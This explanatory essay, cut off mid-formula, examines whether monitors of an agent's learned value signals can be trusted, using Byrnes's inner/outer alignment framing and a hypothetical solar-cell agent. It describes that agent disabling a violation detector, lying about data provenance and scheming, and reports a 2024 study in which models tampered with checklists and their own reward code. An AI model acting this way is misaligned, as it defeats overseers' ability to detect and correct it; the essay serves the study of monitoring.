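# Whether monitors of an advanced agent's value signals can be trusted, and what this has to do with inner alignment

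## What does a monitor of an agent's value signals read?

Some AI designs include learned signals that score each plan the system considers, and a person or a program can monitor those scores before the system acts. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future human-level AI, has asked whether anyone could trust such a monitor when it indicates that a very capable system's plan will almost certainly break no human norms. He answered that this is essentially the question of inner alignment, which means agreement between what training rewards and what a system ends up valuing.

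The scores come from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which an agent tries things and receives a number, called the reward signal, for what happens. The Go-playing program AlphaGo, for instance, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, so it had no reward to go by in the middle of a game. A value function is a learned part of the agent that helps with this by predicting how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. It can give a strong position on move 80 a high score even though the win is a hundred moves away. Researchers also call the value function the critic and the part that chooses what to do the actor, and an agent with both is an actor-critic agent. Any output of the value function is a value signal, and a monitor is a person or program that reads value signals to judge a plan in advance.

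Suppose an energy company asks such an agent for a better solar cell. *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2022), a chapter of an online series on brain-like AI, lists a drive to invent one among the motives that programmers might write into an artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that no animal has. The agent learns that a rival laboratory has measured a promising material but has not yet published the results, and it considers a plan that uses the rival's data. One of several outputs of the agent's value function, the norm read-out, predicts whether a plan will violate human norms, meaning both laws and the unwritten rules that people in a field expect each other to follow. For this plan, the norm read-out is 2%. The monitor receives that figure before the agent sends any messages, but how reliable it is depends on how the agent arrived at it.

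### How the read-out gets its number

Designers commonly train value functions by temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, which corrects each prediction by means of the one that follows it. The rule is

V ← V + α(r + γV′ − V)

Here V is the agent's current prediction, r is the reward it receives at this step, and V′ is its prediction one step later. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the old prediction and a new estimate based on r and V′. The learning rate α sets how much of that gap each update closes.

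The rule does not require r to be something that designers want the agent to pursue. Byrnes applies it to the release of digestive enzymes, which the body has to time well but which is nobody's goal. For the norm read-out, r is the training label, which is 1 when a reviewer or an automatic check records a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose the read-out is V = 0.10 for some plan, with α = 0.5. The agent carries out the plan, a reviewer records a violation, and the episode ends there. Then r = 1 and V′ = 0, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the reading rises by half of that, to 0.55. A second violation of the same kind would raise it to 0.775. If the first episode had ended without a violation, the reading would have dropped from 0.10 to 0.05.

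The predictor updates its readings for earlier thoughts using its readings for later ones. The thought one step before the violation also had a reading of 0.10. No label arrived at that step, so r = 0, but the prediction for the following step is now 0.55. With γ = 1, the earlier reading rises to 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.10) = 0.325. In textbook examples, the warning moves back one step per attempt in this way, which would be far too slow for plans that run for weeks. Byrnes replies that the predictor's input includes concepts that stay active across many steps. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite, so a single lunch can be enough to teach the predictor what the idea leads to. An agent could learn as quickly if the concept of using a rival's data is active both when it plans and when it opens the file.

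If the learning rate is small, the reading settles over many episodes near the average label for the plans that the value function treats as alike. A reading of 2% then means that about 2 in 100 such plans ended with a recorded violation, provided that each episode ends at the first violation and γ is 1. If episodes continue after a violation, the reading estimates the expected number of violations, so 0.02 could mean a 2% chance of one or a 0.2% chance of ten. If γ is 0.99, a violation that is certain to happen 100 steps later gives a reading of 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 0.37. A reading of 2% for a plan whose danger lies that far ahead therefore corresponds to a real chance of about 5.5%, and a company that meant to halt every plan above 5% would allow it if it relied on the reading. The solar-cell example assumes that both conditions hold, so 2% is a plain probability.

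### From a proposed thought to an accepted one

Byrnes based his design on neuroscience. *Two subsystems* divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch. The parts that do, including the cortex and the cerebellum, make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume, and Byrnes calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which the genome wires up in advance. He compares its contents to the dull, specific rules in corporate tax software, such as attaching a certain form when a company files in California or Texas. In the body, one such rule is that cold causes goosebumps. In an AGI built this way, the Steering Subsystem would be more or less entirely code that people write and can read. Byrnes presents his account of the brain as his own hypothesis and doesn't claim a consensus behind it. The monitoring idea doesn't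 depend on that account being right, since programmers could build the two subsystems anyway.

Hand-written code can't refer directly to learned concepts, because nobody can tell before training which units in a network will come to represent debt, soy sauce, or a competitor's unpublished measurements. To solve this, Byrnes proposes a layer of translators, the Thought Assessors.

The cycle begins when the planner, which he calls the Thought Generator, settles on one thought. A thought can be a plan, a memory or anything else the agent can entertain, and it consists of a pattern of activity over the concepts in the agent's learned model of the world. An array of Thought Assessors takes that pattern as input. Each assessor is one component of a many-part value function and predicts a single signal. In a human, one might predict a sweet taste, another goosebumps, and another the release of the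 stress hormone cortisol. Merely thinking about eating candy right now is enough to raise the sweet-taste prediction. Together the predictions form a scorecard that has the same entries whatever the thought was about, so hand-written code can work with it.

The Steering Subsystem then combines the entries into one verdict, using a formula that may be as simple as a weighted average. The verdict also takes into account what the Steering Subsystem can sense directly, such as pain or hunger. If the verdict is high, the thought stays in place and can prompt further thoughts and drive action, but if it is low, the thought is cleared away and the planner comes up with another. The Steering Subsystem then sends each assessor the signal that assessor should have predicted, and the assessors adjust.

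Much of the time, that last step adds no new information, because the hand-written code has no evidence of its own and returns the assessor's guess as if it were the truth. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater. For thirty seconds the motivation to keep climbing rests on a prediction, and only the warmth of the sweater provides evidence. A norm read-out built this way would learn from the occasional recorded violation or clearance, and in between it would learn only to match its own later guesses. The textbook rule instead counts a step at which no reviewer objects as r = 0, so an episode that ends with an unnoticed violation lowers the reading exactly as good conduct does.

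The assessors score thoughts, so their scores also depend on how the agent conceives of what it is about to do. Byrnes observes that going to the gym and going to the gym to get fit may involve the same movements and still differ in appeal. The solar-cell agent could represent the same download as using a rival's unpublished data or as checking the company's measurements against an outside source, and the norm read-out could give the two different readings. The monitor gets the reading for whichever version the planner produced.

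### A fixed list of questions

An ordinary value function has a single output, which is nearly useless to an overseer. *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (Byrnes, 2021) gives the example of an AGI thinking about its own thinking. The value function returns the same high number whether the thought is part of a scheme to sabotage the tools people use to inspect the system or a harmless improvement to the AGI's methods.

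His remedy is to keep apart what designers usually add up. If total reward is a sum of components, r = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, the agent can learn a separate value for each:

Vᵢ ← Vᵢ + α(rᵢ + γVᵢ′ − Vᵢ)

The n updates add up to the ordinary update for the total, so an agent that ranks plans by V₁ + … + Vₙ makes the same choices as it would with one score. Byrnes claims that the change makes no difference to what the system does. This is exactly true when the agent stores its values in a table. In a neural network whose outputs share internal layers, the separate predictions would also alter what those layers learn, so the match can only be approximate. Byrnes estimates the overhead at a few percent for about 20 outputs, because the connections to the final layer make up a very small part of a typical network.

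Suppose the solar-cell agent gives a total value of 0.80 both to repeating the company's own tests and to using the rival's data. The first plan gets 0.30 from expected progress on the cell and 0.50 from the supervisor's expected approval, while the second gets 0.75 from progress and 0.05 from approval. A monitor that reads only totals would miss this difference, but one that reads components would show that almost none of the second plan's value comes from expected approval. That is a reason to look more closely at the plan, whatever the norm read-out shows.

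The norm read-out need not be part of that sum. Designers can let it count against a plan, or they can give it a weight of zero, so that it informs the monitor without affecting the agent's choices. A monitor can read any actor-critic agent in this way if its value function has enough parts, even if the architecture isn't brain-like. Commenters on *Multi-dimensional rewards* pointed Byrnes to precedents in conventional machine learning, among them Horde, a 2011 architecture that learns many predictions in parallel, and OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2 whose developers gave it extra prediction outputs mostly for diagnosis.

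If the read-out does count towards the agent's decision, the formula that combines the components matters. Byrnes mentions taking the minimum of the components, so that the agent acts only when every one of them favours the plan. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes another option, which sets a minimum for one objective and maximises a second. Applied to the solar-cell agent, it might discard every plan with a norm reading above 5% and pick the best of the remainder. Byrnes raised the objection that any such formula is itself a single, more complicated objective, so that talking of many components adds nothing. He answered that a person can inspect the components and change the formula while the agent is running, and that neither is possible once the components are merged into a single number.

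He calls the result ersatz interpretability, meaning an inferior substitute for full interpretability. He defines full interpretability as the ability to look into any part of a trained network and understand what it does, how and why. The assessors cover only a list of questions that somebody chose in advance, and their outputs are imprecise. In his example, the output of an assessor for eating indicates that a thought involves eating, or at least things that have gone together with eating in the past. If nobody trained an assessor for misleading an auditor, the scorecard will have no entry for it.

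The substitute's one real advantage is that it works even when overseers don't understand the agent's thoughts. A thought may appeal to an agent because it applies a mental strategy that has helped with brainstorming, which has helped with proving theorems, which has helped with debugging code, and so on through ten more links to something that the reward function rewards. No human overseer is likely to follow this chain. But the value for each component travels back along it separately, so the scorecard still gives a hint about which drive makes the thought attractive, such as curiosity or a drive to follow norms. It doesn't show what the agent would do to satisfy that drive, so a plan that gets nearly all its value from progress on the solar cell could be an honest shortcut or a burglary.

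### Two meanings of inner alignment

An agent of this kind can depart from its designers' wishes in two ways. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2022) defines outer alignment as agreement between the designers' intentions and the reward function, which in his design is part of the Steering Subsystem's code. Inner alignment is agreement between the reward function and the learned value function. When the planner proposes a plan, its value should reflect the actual expected reward from carrying it out. An agent with both kinds of alignment would be trying to do what its designers intended it to try to do. Similarly, the norm read-out's training label can fail to match human norms, and its predictions can fail to match the label.

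Byrnes illustrates a gap at the inner joint with a human example. He has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but the idea of taking it doesn't appeal to him, because reading neuroscience papers does not update his value function the way one dose would. By his definition this is a lapse of inner alignment, though a fortunate one. Monitoring has to account for the same kind of gap, since an agent's model of the world can contain a fact that its value signals do not reflect. The solar-cell agent might accurately represent that the rival would sue while its norm read-out stays at 2%.

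The terms are older than this usage. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced them in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization* to describe a different situation. *Inner Alignment*, an unofficial plain-language explanation of that work, starts with the usual picture of deep learning, in which one chooses a problem, decides on a space of possible solutions and finds a good one in that space. Hubinger and colleagues worried about the case in which the solution is a learned algorithm that itself searches for whatever scores well by an objective of its own. They call such an algorithm a mesa-optimiser, its objective the mesa-objective, and the objective that guided training the base objective. In their sense, inner alignment is agreement between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and outer alignment is agreement between the base objective and what the designers want. The Future of Life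 Institute (2020), introducing a podcast interview with Hubinger, used a looser description that fits either sense: alignment between a model and the objective function that its developers use to train it.

*The technical alignment problem* warns readers about the double usage and traces it to two pictures of how brain-like AI might be developed. In the first, an automated search, like evolution, produces a whole mind, including its drives. In the second, people write the learning algorithm and the drives, much as the genome specifies them, and training corresponds to a single lifetime. The same failure can be classed as inner under one picture and outer under the other. For example, natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people now use contraception and still enjoy sex. For Hubinger and colleagues this is the standard example of an inner failure, since what people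 pursue differs from the objective that shaped them. In Byrnes's scheme, with evolution as the designer, it is mainly an outer failure, because the innate drives reward sex and never rewarded having descendants as such.

Byrnes says his division is clean only when reward depends on outward behaviour and events. If designers also let the scorecard feed back into the reward, so that the agent gains or loses reward for what it is thinking, a given fault may no longer belong clearly to one side or the other.

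For someone building a monitor, the two senses of inner alignment differ most in where the monitor must look. Byrnes's definition needs only a reward function and a critic, and since the designers built the critic as a separate component, they know which output is its value estimate. A mesa-objective has no such output. It would be somewhere in a network's learned weights, in a form nobody chose, and a monitor would have to locate it before reading anything. The same difficulty arises with language models, which usually run without a separate critic.

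## Is trusting the monitor the same problem as inner alignment?

Byrnes's answer is right about the read-out's predictions, but it leaves out the quality of the labels that the read-out learns to predict. Three numbers for any plan p make the difference visible. N(p) is 1 if the plan would really violate human norms and 0 if it wouldn't. s(p) is the training label, also 1 or 0, that the plan would receive if the agent carried it out. m(p) is the plan's norm reading, between 0 and 1. A company that relies on the monitor needs m to be close to N, and the distance between them obeys a simple rule:

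|m − N| ≤ |m − s| + |s − N|

This is the triangle inequality, which holds because a detour through s can't be shorter than the direct route. The prediction gap, |m − s|, measures how badly the read-out predicts its label, and the label gap, |s − N|, measures how badly the label reflects the truth. In Byrnes's terms, a prediction gap is a failure of inner alignment and a label gap is a failure of outer alignment. *The technical alignment problem* defines inner alignment for the Thought Assessors in general, with the value function as an especially important case, so the definition covers even a norm read-out that has no weight in the agent's decisions.

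If the reviewers' labels are always correct, then s = N and |m − N| = |m − s|. The two problems are then "essentially equivalent", because any read-out that matches its label is true. But if some labels are wrong, a perfectly inner-aligned read-out can still be wrong about norms.

The same inequality holds when N and s stand for probabilities. Suppose that 90% of plans like the one to use the rival's data break a norm, but the reviewers see only what the agent files in the project log and record a violation in 5% of cases. If the monitor's reading is 2%, the prediction gap is 3 percentage points, the label gap is 85, and the reading is off by 88. Perfecting the predictor would raise the reading to 5%, which is still off by 85 points.

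Developers might also not notice the problem. They can estimate the prediction gap by comparing readings with labels. If the monitor let through 1,000 plans with readings of about 2% and the reviewers recorded 20 violations, the read-out would look well calibrated. But if the reviewers missed violations in another 50 of those plans, the real rate would be 7%. Further comparison with the reviewers' records couldn't reveal this, because the records themselves are wrong.

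Part of the label gap comes from ordinary human error, and part can come from the agent's conduct. Scott Emmons described a way to separate them in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP (2024). He and his colleagues define E⁺ as the amount by which a person overestimates what is happening in the agent's environment. Its value under the optimal policy gives a baseline for human error. One of their two conditions for "deceptive inflation" is that the agent's behaviour raises E⁺ above that baseline. An unnoticed norm violation is an overestimate of this kind. If reviewers overlook accidental violations in 1% of projects when the agent follows the optimal policy, and overlook violations in 6% when the actual agent does the work, the agent's conduct accounts for the other 5 percentage points.

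### Four cases

In every row of this table, the agent plans to use the rival laboratory's unpublished data without permission, so N = 1. The rows differ in what the reviewers would find and what the read-out has learned.

| Case | The solar-cell plan | Label s | Reading m | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gaps small | The agent will download the data over the company network, and reviewers check the network log. | 1 | 0.97 | The monitor stops the plan. |
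| Prediction gap only | Reviewers would find the download, but the agent represents it as checking the company's measurements against an outside source. | 1 | 0.02 | The monitor lets the plan through. Reviewers record a violation, and the reading for similar plans rises. |
| Label gap only | A contractor will pass on the data, and reviewers never look at contractors' files. | 0 | 0.02 | The monitor lets the plan through. Nobody records a violation, and the reading stays low. |
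| Both gaps large | A contractor will pass on the data, but the read-out has learned from other cases to respond to any use of data without permission. | 0 | 0.97 | The monitor stops the plan, although the read-out has mispredicted its label. |

In the last row, the monitor works because both kinds of alignment have failed. This happens because s and N can only be 0 or 1, so when s is wrong it is the opposite of N, and moving m away from s brings it closer to N. With probabilities, the errors can also add up, as in the example with the 88-point error.

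A monitor in this lucky position could lose its accuracy through further training. Suppose the agent carries out five contractor plans in training, before anyone has connected the monitor, and the reviewers miss all five violations. Each update makes the read-out a better predictor of its label, but with a learning rate of 0.5, the reading falls from 0.97 to about 0.49, 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. The plan would then pass a monitor that stops everything above 5%.

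### Good readings from a bad agent, and the reverse

Trusting the monitor and achieving inner alignment are different problems, because an agent with bad values can still have a reliable monitor. Suppose the designers give the norm read-out a weight of zero, so that the solar-cell agent ranks plans only by expected progress and approval. The agent predicts that using the rival's data would violate a norm, with a reading of 0.97, but still puts that plan at the top of its list. The monitor picks up the 0.97 reading and stops the plan, as the company intended.

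In a forum discussion, Byrnes described an agent like this, a "pretty weirdly misaligned AGI" with a very effective predictor of catastrophes attached. The predictor would check whether a plan resembled murder, deception, or things that might upset lots of people. He stipulated that it never missed a case, and observed that asking how well the agent approximates the intended value function is then not quite the right way to frame the problem. Another participant had proposed a standard for the value function, that its predictions should be good on average and also never catastrophically bad, or only with very low probability. That standard suits a norm read-out, because one that is wrong about one plan in a thousand has an excellent average, but the company could still lose everything on that one plan.

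The monitor therefore needs inner alignment in only one component. An accurate total doesn't guarantee that each component is accurate, because errors in different components can cancel out.

Conversely, an agent with good values can break a norm because its model of the world is wrong. Suppose it finds the rival's measurements on a public server and takes them for published results. In fact, an employee uploaded them by mistake, and the rival has asked everyone to delete them. A reading of 2% is sensible for using published data, but this plan violates a norm. The reviewers know about the rival's request and would record a violation, so s = 1 and the prediction gap is 0.98.

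It would be odd to call this inner misalignment, since nothing is wrong with what the agent values. The prediction gap needs a further division. Let ŝ be the label that the plan would receive if the agent's picture of the world were correct. Then

|m − s| ≤ |m − ŝ| + |ŝ − s|

Here m = 0.02, ŝ = 0 and s = 1, so nearly all the error is ignorance, the difference between ŝ and s. In Byrnes's design, this division follows from the separate roles of the world-model and the value function. If someone thinks about picking the lock of a cabinet to get candy, the world-model supplies the expectation that the plan will work, and the value function evaluates only how good it would be to eat the candy. A norm read-out of this kind takes the agent's thought as given, so it can't correct a false belief in it. Better knowledge of the world should reduce this kind of error, but it won't make the reviewers'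 labels more accurate.

### When better prediction makes the monitor worse

Now suppose the agent switches off the program that checks the network log before it downloads the rival's data. The plan still breaks a norm, so N = 1, but no one records a violation, so s = 0. A monitor that predicts the label perfectly gives a reading of 0, so it has no prediction gap but is as wrong as it can be about N. More training on the same labels can't fix this, but a second check that recorded the tampering could, by changing s back to 1.

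The effect is worse if the norm read-out also counts in the agent's decision. Suppose the agent scores each plan as expected progress minus the norm reading:

| Plan | Expected progress | Score if m predicts the label perfectly | Score if m predicts real violations perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the company's own tests | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Use the rival's data with the detector on | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
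| Switch off the detector, then use the rival's data | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 |

The third plan makes 0.05 less progress because the tampering takes time. An agent whose read-out predicts the label perfectly picks this plan, which combines the original violation with sabotage, and its monitor gives no warning. An agent whose read-out predicts real violations repeats the company's tests instead. A capable agent that searches through many plans is more likely to find one like the third.

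Some evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to interfere with the signals used to judge them. In research from 2024, Anthropic gave language models a series of tasks with increasingly serious ways to cheat, ending with access to a version of their own code. Models that had learned to flatter users later altered a checklist to hide unfinished work, and models that had learned to alter the checklist sometimes rewrote their own reward function, even though that step was new to them. Some also changed a file to hide what they had done. The research shows that an agent can change s without changing N. But the set-up was artificial and the models had no separate norm read-out, so it doesn't show what a monitor would have read beforehand.

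Byrnes describes a closely related dilemma for the value function as a whole. It concerns wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to encourage. *The technical alignment problem* argues that if the Thought Assessors learn to predict reward with complete accuracy, a plan to hack into the Steering Subsystem and set the reward to infinity will look very appealing, and the agent will carry it out. If they don't, the agent is inner-misaligned by definition. For the norm read-out, the corresponding plan would give the agent a record with no violations instead of an infinite reward.

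To escape the dilemma, Byrnes stops using inner alignment as the test. He calls an update to the value function good if it brings the agent's judgement of plans closer to what the designers intended, and bad if it does the opposite. He accepts that an update that makes secret hacking more attractive increases inner alignment if it improves the prediction of reward, but he still wants to prevent it. For the monitor, an update is therefore good if it reduces |m − N|, whatever it does to |m − s|. When the reading for the contractor plan fell from 0.97 to 0.49, the prediction gap shrank by about half, but the error about norms grew from 0.03 to 0.51.

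How serious the problem is for a real agent depends on its experience. As with Byrnes's indifference to cocaine, knowing about a reward changes the value function much less than receiving it. An agent that has never switched off a detector might still give a plan to do so a high norm reading, because the plan resembles acts of sabotage that reviewers have punished. The monitor would then be safe only because the read-out had not yet learned how its labels work. Designers can't solve this by stopping the learning early, because the assessors start out random and need training before their readings mean anything.

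Readers of Byrnes's chapter disagreed about which side of the dilemma to accept. One would rather align an agent closely with its reward function and accept a risk of wireheading that they consider low. They think that large datasets of human values can yield a robust reward function, and that training the agent on those values before it becomes superhumanly capable would make it protect those values. Another thought perfect inner alignment was undesirable if it means predicting reward and planning to maximize it. The first reader's position is reasonable if the labels remain correct for plans that interfere with labelling, because an accurate read-out would then give a warning about the detector plan. But this assumes that designers can close the label gap in the hardest cases.

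Byrnes thinks dividing alignment into inner and outer is an excellent starting point, but he doesn't expect a separate solution for each half. He hopes for methods, such as interpretability, that connect the designers' intentions directly to the agent's goals. For the monitor, such a method would have to provide evidence about N that doesn't pass through s.

### Lying and getting caught lying

Suppose the agent has used the rival's data and tells its supervisor that the company's own laboratory produced the measurements. Its designers can penalise the lie only if they find out about it. Byrnes has used this difficulty to illustrate both inner and outer misalignment. *The technical alignment problem* lists it under inner alignment, because many value functions fit the same history of rewards, and an aversion to getting caught may fit it at least as well as an aversion to lying. In *"Behaviorist"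 RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he blames the reward function, specifically the kind he calls behaviourist, which depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He argues that such rewards will miss sufficiently sneaky misconduct and eventually lead to AI that schemes, meaning that it pretends to be cooperative while secretly looking for chances to do serious harm.

The failure can be one of inner alignment or of the label, depending on which label an uncaught lie would receive. Suppose the supervisor immediately discovered all 100 lies told in training. A read-out that responds to lying and a second that responds to lies the supervisor will immediately discover would give the same readings for all 100. When the agent then considers a lie that the supervisor can't check, the first reads 0.97 and the second reads 0.02. If auditors would expose the lie a year later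 and record a violation, then s = 1, and the second read-out has a large prediction gap, which is a failure of inner alignment. If nobody would ever find out, then s = 0, and the second read-out predicts the label almost perfectly. The failure is then in the label, and the first read-out counts as inner-misaligned even though it is the one the designers wanted.

The distinction determines how to fix a monitor. If auditors would record the lie, training on more audited cases can teach the read-out to recognise it. If no label would ever register the lie, more labels of the same kind further train the read-out to predict whether lies will be discovered. This second case can arise in an ordinary training set. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) describes a simplified chatbot whose critic reads the chatbot's internal thoughts and learns to predict human ratings. The critic could reward honesty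 by comparing a statement with what the chatbot believes, or it could compare the statement with what the chatbot expects the user to believe. The chatbot needs both comparisons to predict how the user will respond, so neither is much harder for the critic to learn than the other, but the comparison with the user's expected beliefs predicts the ratings better.

If reviewers label 1,000 statements, 100 of them false, and catch 90 of the false ones but wrongly reject 20 true ones, a predictor that responds only to honesty will disagree with their labels 30 times. A predictor with a good model of the reviewers could match every label, and training would push the critic towards modelling them. The analysis is a thought experiment, and *What Values May an AI Learn?* warns that what a critic learns in practice may be much messier. It also distinguishes its chatbot from current language models,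 which start by generalising from human reasoning. But the argument requires little more than labels with predictable mistakes and a learner that can predict them.

A capable agent has to understand norm violations because they are a real feature of the world, but its critic may still learn a different concept, according to a comment on the same post. Pressure to model the environment shapes the agent's world-model, while pressure to model the reward signal shapes the critic. The critic uses concepts from the world-model, which makes some outcomes more likely than others but doesn't guarantee that it will learn the one the designers intended. For example, an agent could understand what a norm violation is while its norm read-out tracks whether the reviewers will object.

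Observing more good behaviour doesn't show which one the read-out tracks. Marius Hobbhahn makes a similar point about scheming in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. One model may be truthful because training has made it honest, and another because it has detected that its developers are testing it. Both behave the same way in the test, so a reviewer who sees only their behaviour will give them the same label.

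As a remedy, Byrnes prefers a reward that also depends on what the agent is thinking. A reader of his post on scheming objected that the same argument applies to any imperfect reward of this kind, because an agent could also get away with faking the internal signs that the reward function checks. Access to thoughts would probably still help, since it lets designers penalise some plans that leave no outward trace. But that access has to add information. If the code recorded a violation whenever the norm read-out exceeded 50%, the labels would always match the read-out, and their agreement wouldn't show whether the plan broke a norm.

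### Aims that the value function does not contain

So far we have assumed that the agent's aims are all in its value function. Inner alignment, in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, raises the possibility that the planner or the world-model of an actor-critic agent develops an objective of its own. The value signals could then predict reward accurately while that part of the agent worked towards something they don't represent.

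In a forum exchange about this possibility, Byrnes said he thought this failure was unlikely. He expects the main danger to come from a system whose planner and critic do their intended jobs but which still arrives at a catastrophic plan. If programmers build a world-model as part of an explicit design, he argued, its learning algorithm will search among plausible models of the world rather than among arbitrary programs. He added that learning a complete planning agent from scratch inside the world-model would be a very inefficient way to get abilities the programmers have already built in.

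The other participant then offered a more gradual route that doesn't require a hidden agent. An agent starts asking itself what its goals are. Plans that start from a clear answer turn out better, so the value function comes to favour asking the question. The agent then learns to estimate explicitly how well each plan would serve the goals it has identified, and these estimates prove more accurate than the value function's own. Eventually the value function does little more than pass them on. The agent is now optimising for what it believes its goals are, which may differ from what the value function would have favoured. For instance, an explicit calculation might count saving 1,000 lives as 1,000 times as good as saving one, while the value function doesn't respond in proportion.

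Byrnes answered that a goal in the world-model has no motivating force until the value function gives it some. If he declared that his utility was the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons, he would feel no urge to increase it. The value function also keeps learning from reward, so it will stop favouring a way of thinking that repeatedly fails to bring reward. He compared this to a depressed jazz lover who no longer enjoys music and learns not to bother turning it on. The other participant agreed that a habit of productive thinking would eventually lose its appeal without reward, and also thought it fairly unlikely that the agent's explicit goals would differ greatly from its value function in familiar situations. They still worried that the same values can extend to new situations in many different ways.

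Byrnes's reply is convincing for an agent that receives reward often. It is less reassuring for a project that runs for months before anyone can judge the result, because the agent would act on the goal before the correction arrived. The route through self-modelling would also make the scorecard less informative. If a plan gets its value from the thought "this serves my goals", the scorecard's components may show which drives once rewarded that way of thinking, but not what the goals are.

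*Human preferences as RL critic values* is more hopeful, suggesting that the critic may largely govern the behaviour of humans and of AI systems modelled on the brain. A system's values would then be simpler to read and edit in the critic than in the representations and habits of the rest of the network. This view is compatible with most of what Byrnes says in the exchange, and if it is right, a monitor of value signals is at least applied to the right part of the agent.

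Even if it is wrong, a hidden aim need not make the norm read-out inaccurate. The read-out predicts whether a plan will lead to a violation, and it can do that without knowing why the agent wants to carry the plan out. What it can't cover is a difference between the plan it scored and what the agent goes on to do. If p is the plan that the monitor approved and q is what the agent actually does, the error has a third possible source:

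|m(p) − N(q)| ≤ |m(p) − s(p)| + |s(p) − N(p)| + |N(p) − N(q)|

Suppose the agent submits a plan to repeat the company's own tests. The plan breaks no norm, and the monitor correctly gives it a reading of 1%. Another part of the agent then uses the laboratory access to copy the rival's data. The prediction gap is only 0.01 and the label gap is zero, but the agent has committed a violation that it never submitted to the monitor for scoring.

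## Why might a monitor that was accurate in training be wrong about a new plan?

Even if the reviewers' labels are always correct and the agent does exactly what it submits, a norm read-out can match every label in training and still be wrong about the next plan. Suppose that whenever the solar-cell agent used a rival's data in training, the file came through one contractor's file-sharing service, and that the agent used the service for nothing else. Reviewers recorded a violation every time. Let x₁ be 1 when the agent's concept of a rival's data is active in its thought and 0 otherwise, let x₂ do the same for the service, and let the read-out be a weighted sum:

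m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In training, x₁ and x₂ are always both 1 or both 0, so every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the labels perfectly. Suppose the agent now considers copying the rival's data from a laptop that someone left behind at a conference. Here x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the reading is w₁, which could be anything from 0 to 1. More training episodes of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range.

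*The technical alignment problem* makes this point about value functions in general. Byrnes considers the problem especially severe for AGI because a capable agent will think of things that were not in its training, such as a new invention or a wormhole. The value function has no data on such a thought, so it matches parts of the thought to parts of older ones. For the laptop plan, these parts might include copying a file and attending a conference, neither of which has caused problems before. Byrnes regards having new ideas as the essence of intelligence, so the value function is most likely to be wrong about the ideas that make a capable agent useful.

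### Credit for the wrong concept

When more than one set of weights fits the training data, the learning rule determines which set results. In a weighted sum like this one, each update changes a weight by the learning rate times the prediction error times that concept's activity. If both weights start at zero and both concepts are active, the weights rise together and settle at 0.5. The laptop plan then gets a reading of 50%, so a company that halts every plan above 5% would stop the plan.

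The outcome is worse if the agent misunderstood what it was doing. Suppose it represented the early downloads as checking the company's measurements against an outside source. The concept of a rival's data was then inactive, so training put all the weight on the file-sharing service, giving w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. The agent may later recognize that it was downloading a rival's data, but this doesn't correct the read-out. The reading for those downloads is already 1, so the prediction error is zero and w₁ doesn't change. Because w₁ stays at 0, the laptop plan gets a reading of 0.

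Byrnes calls this a credit assignment failure. If Tessa punches him in the stomach and he mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, he will later feel skittish around Jessa. Human superstitions are another example. The learning algorithm relies on the agent having correctly modelled what caused the reward, and it can give credit only to concepts that the agent has, of which there are hardly any early in training. *What Values May an AI Learn?* suggests that the critic of its simplified chatbot might begin by checking whether the chatbot expects the user to reply with a word like "great" or "amazing", and only later learn more complex functions.

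### When the agent's concepts change

A read-out with the right weights can also go wrong because the concepts those weights apply to change. Byrnes discusses this as an ontological crisis, in which an agent has to rebuild part of its world-model on a new foundation. For example, a person who loses their faith may find that the goal of getting into heaven no longer makes sense. Similarly, an AGI might learn the goal of doing what its programmer wants while it models the programmer as a single rational agent. Once it discovers that people have contradictory wishes that depend on context, it is no longer clear what the goal refers to.

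Suppose the solar-cell agent's read-out has the ideal weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The agent then studies intellectual property law and splits its concept of other people's data into trade secrets, copyrighted text and shared records. The old unit now responds only to copyrighted text, and the rival's measurements activate a new unit that has no weight in the read-out, so the reading for the same plan falls from 1 to 0. New labels would correct this if the read-out were still learning, but if the company froze it after testing, it would stay wrong.

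Nobody knows in advance when such a change will come. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and has gained more and more autonomy. It then reads a philosophy book, converts to panpsychism (the view that everything has some kind of mind), and stops valuing human lives above rocks. A long record of accurate readings is only weak evidence that such a change won't happen, since it covers only the concepts the agent had at the time. The company could rerun old plans with known labels after every major update, which would catch the change in the legal example but miss one that affected only plans unlike the old ones.

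### What perfect data leave open

Mathematicians can say exactly how much a training record leaves undecided. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, studied what various kinds of data reveal about a reward function when the supply of data is unlimited. They treat a kind of data as a function f that turns a reward function R into observations. If f(R) = f(R′), no amount of that data can tell R from R′, and the reward function is only partially identifiable. This does no harm if the thing one wants to compute, g, comes out the same for both:

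f(R) = f(R′) ⟹ g(R) = g(R′)

For the monitor, f(R) is the training record and g(R) is the correct reading for a new plan.

Suppose the reviewers report the exact total of violations for every episode that could occur in the training environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that even this leaves two kinds of freedom. The reward for any step that the agent can't reach in training could be anything at all, so if the training simulator has no detector to switch off, the labels don't constrain the reward for switching one off. Reward can also move from one step to another by what researchers call potential shaping:

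R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

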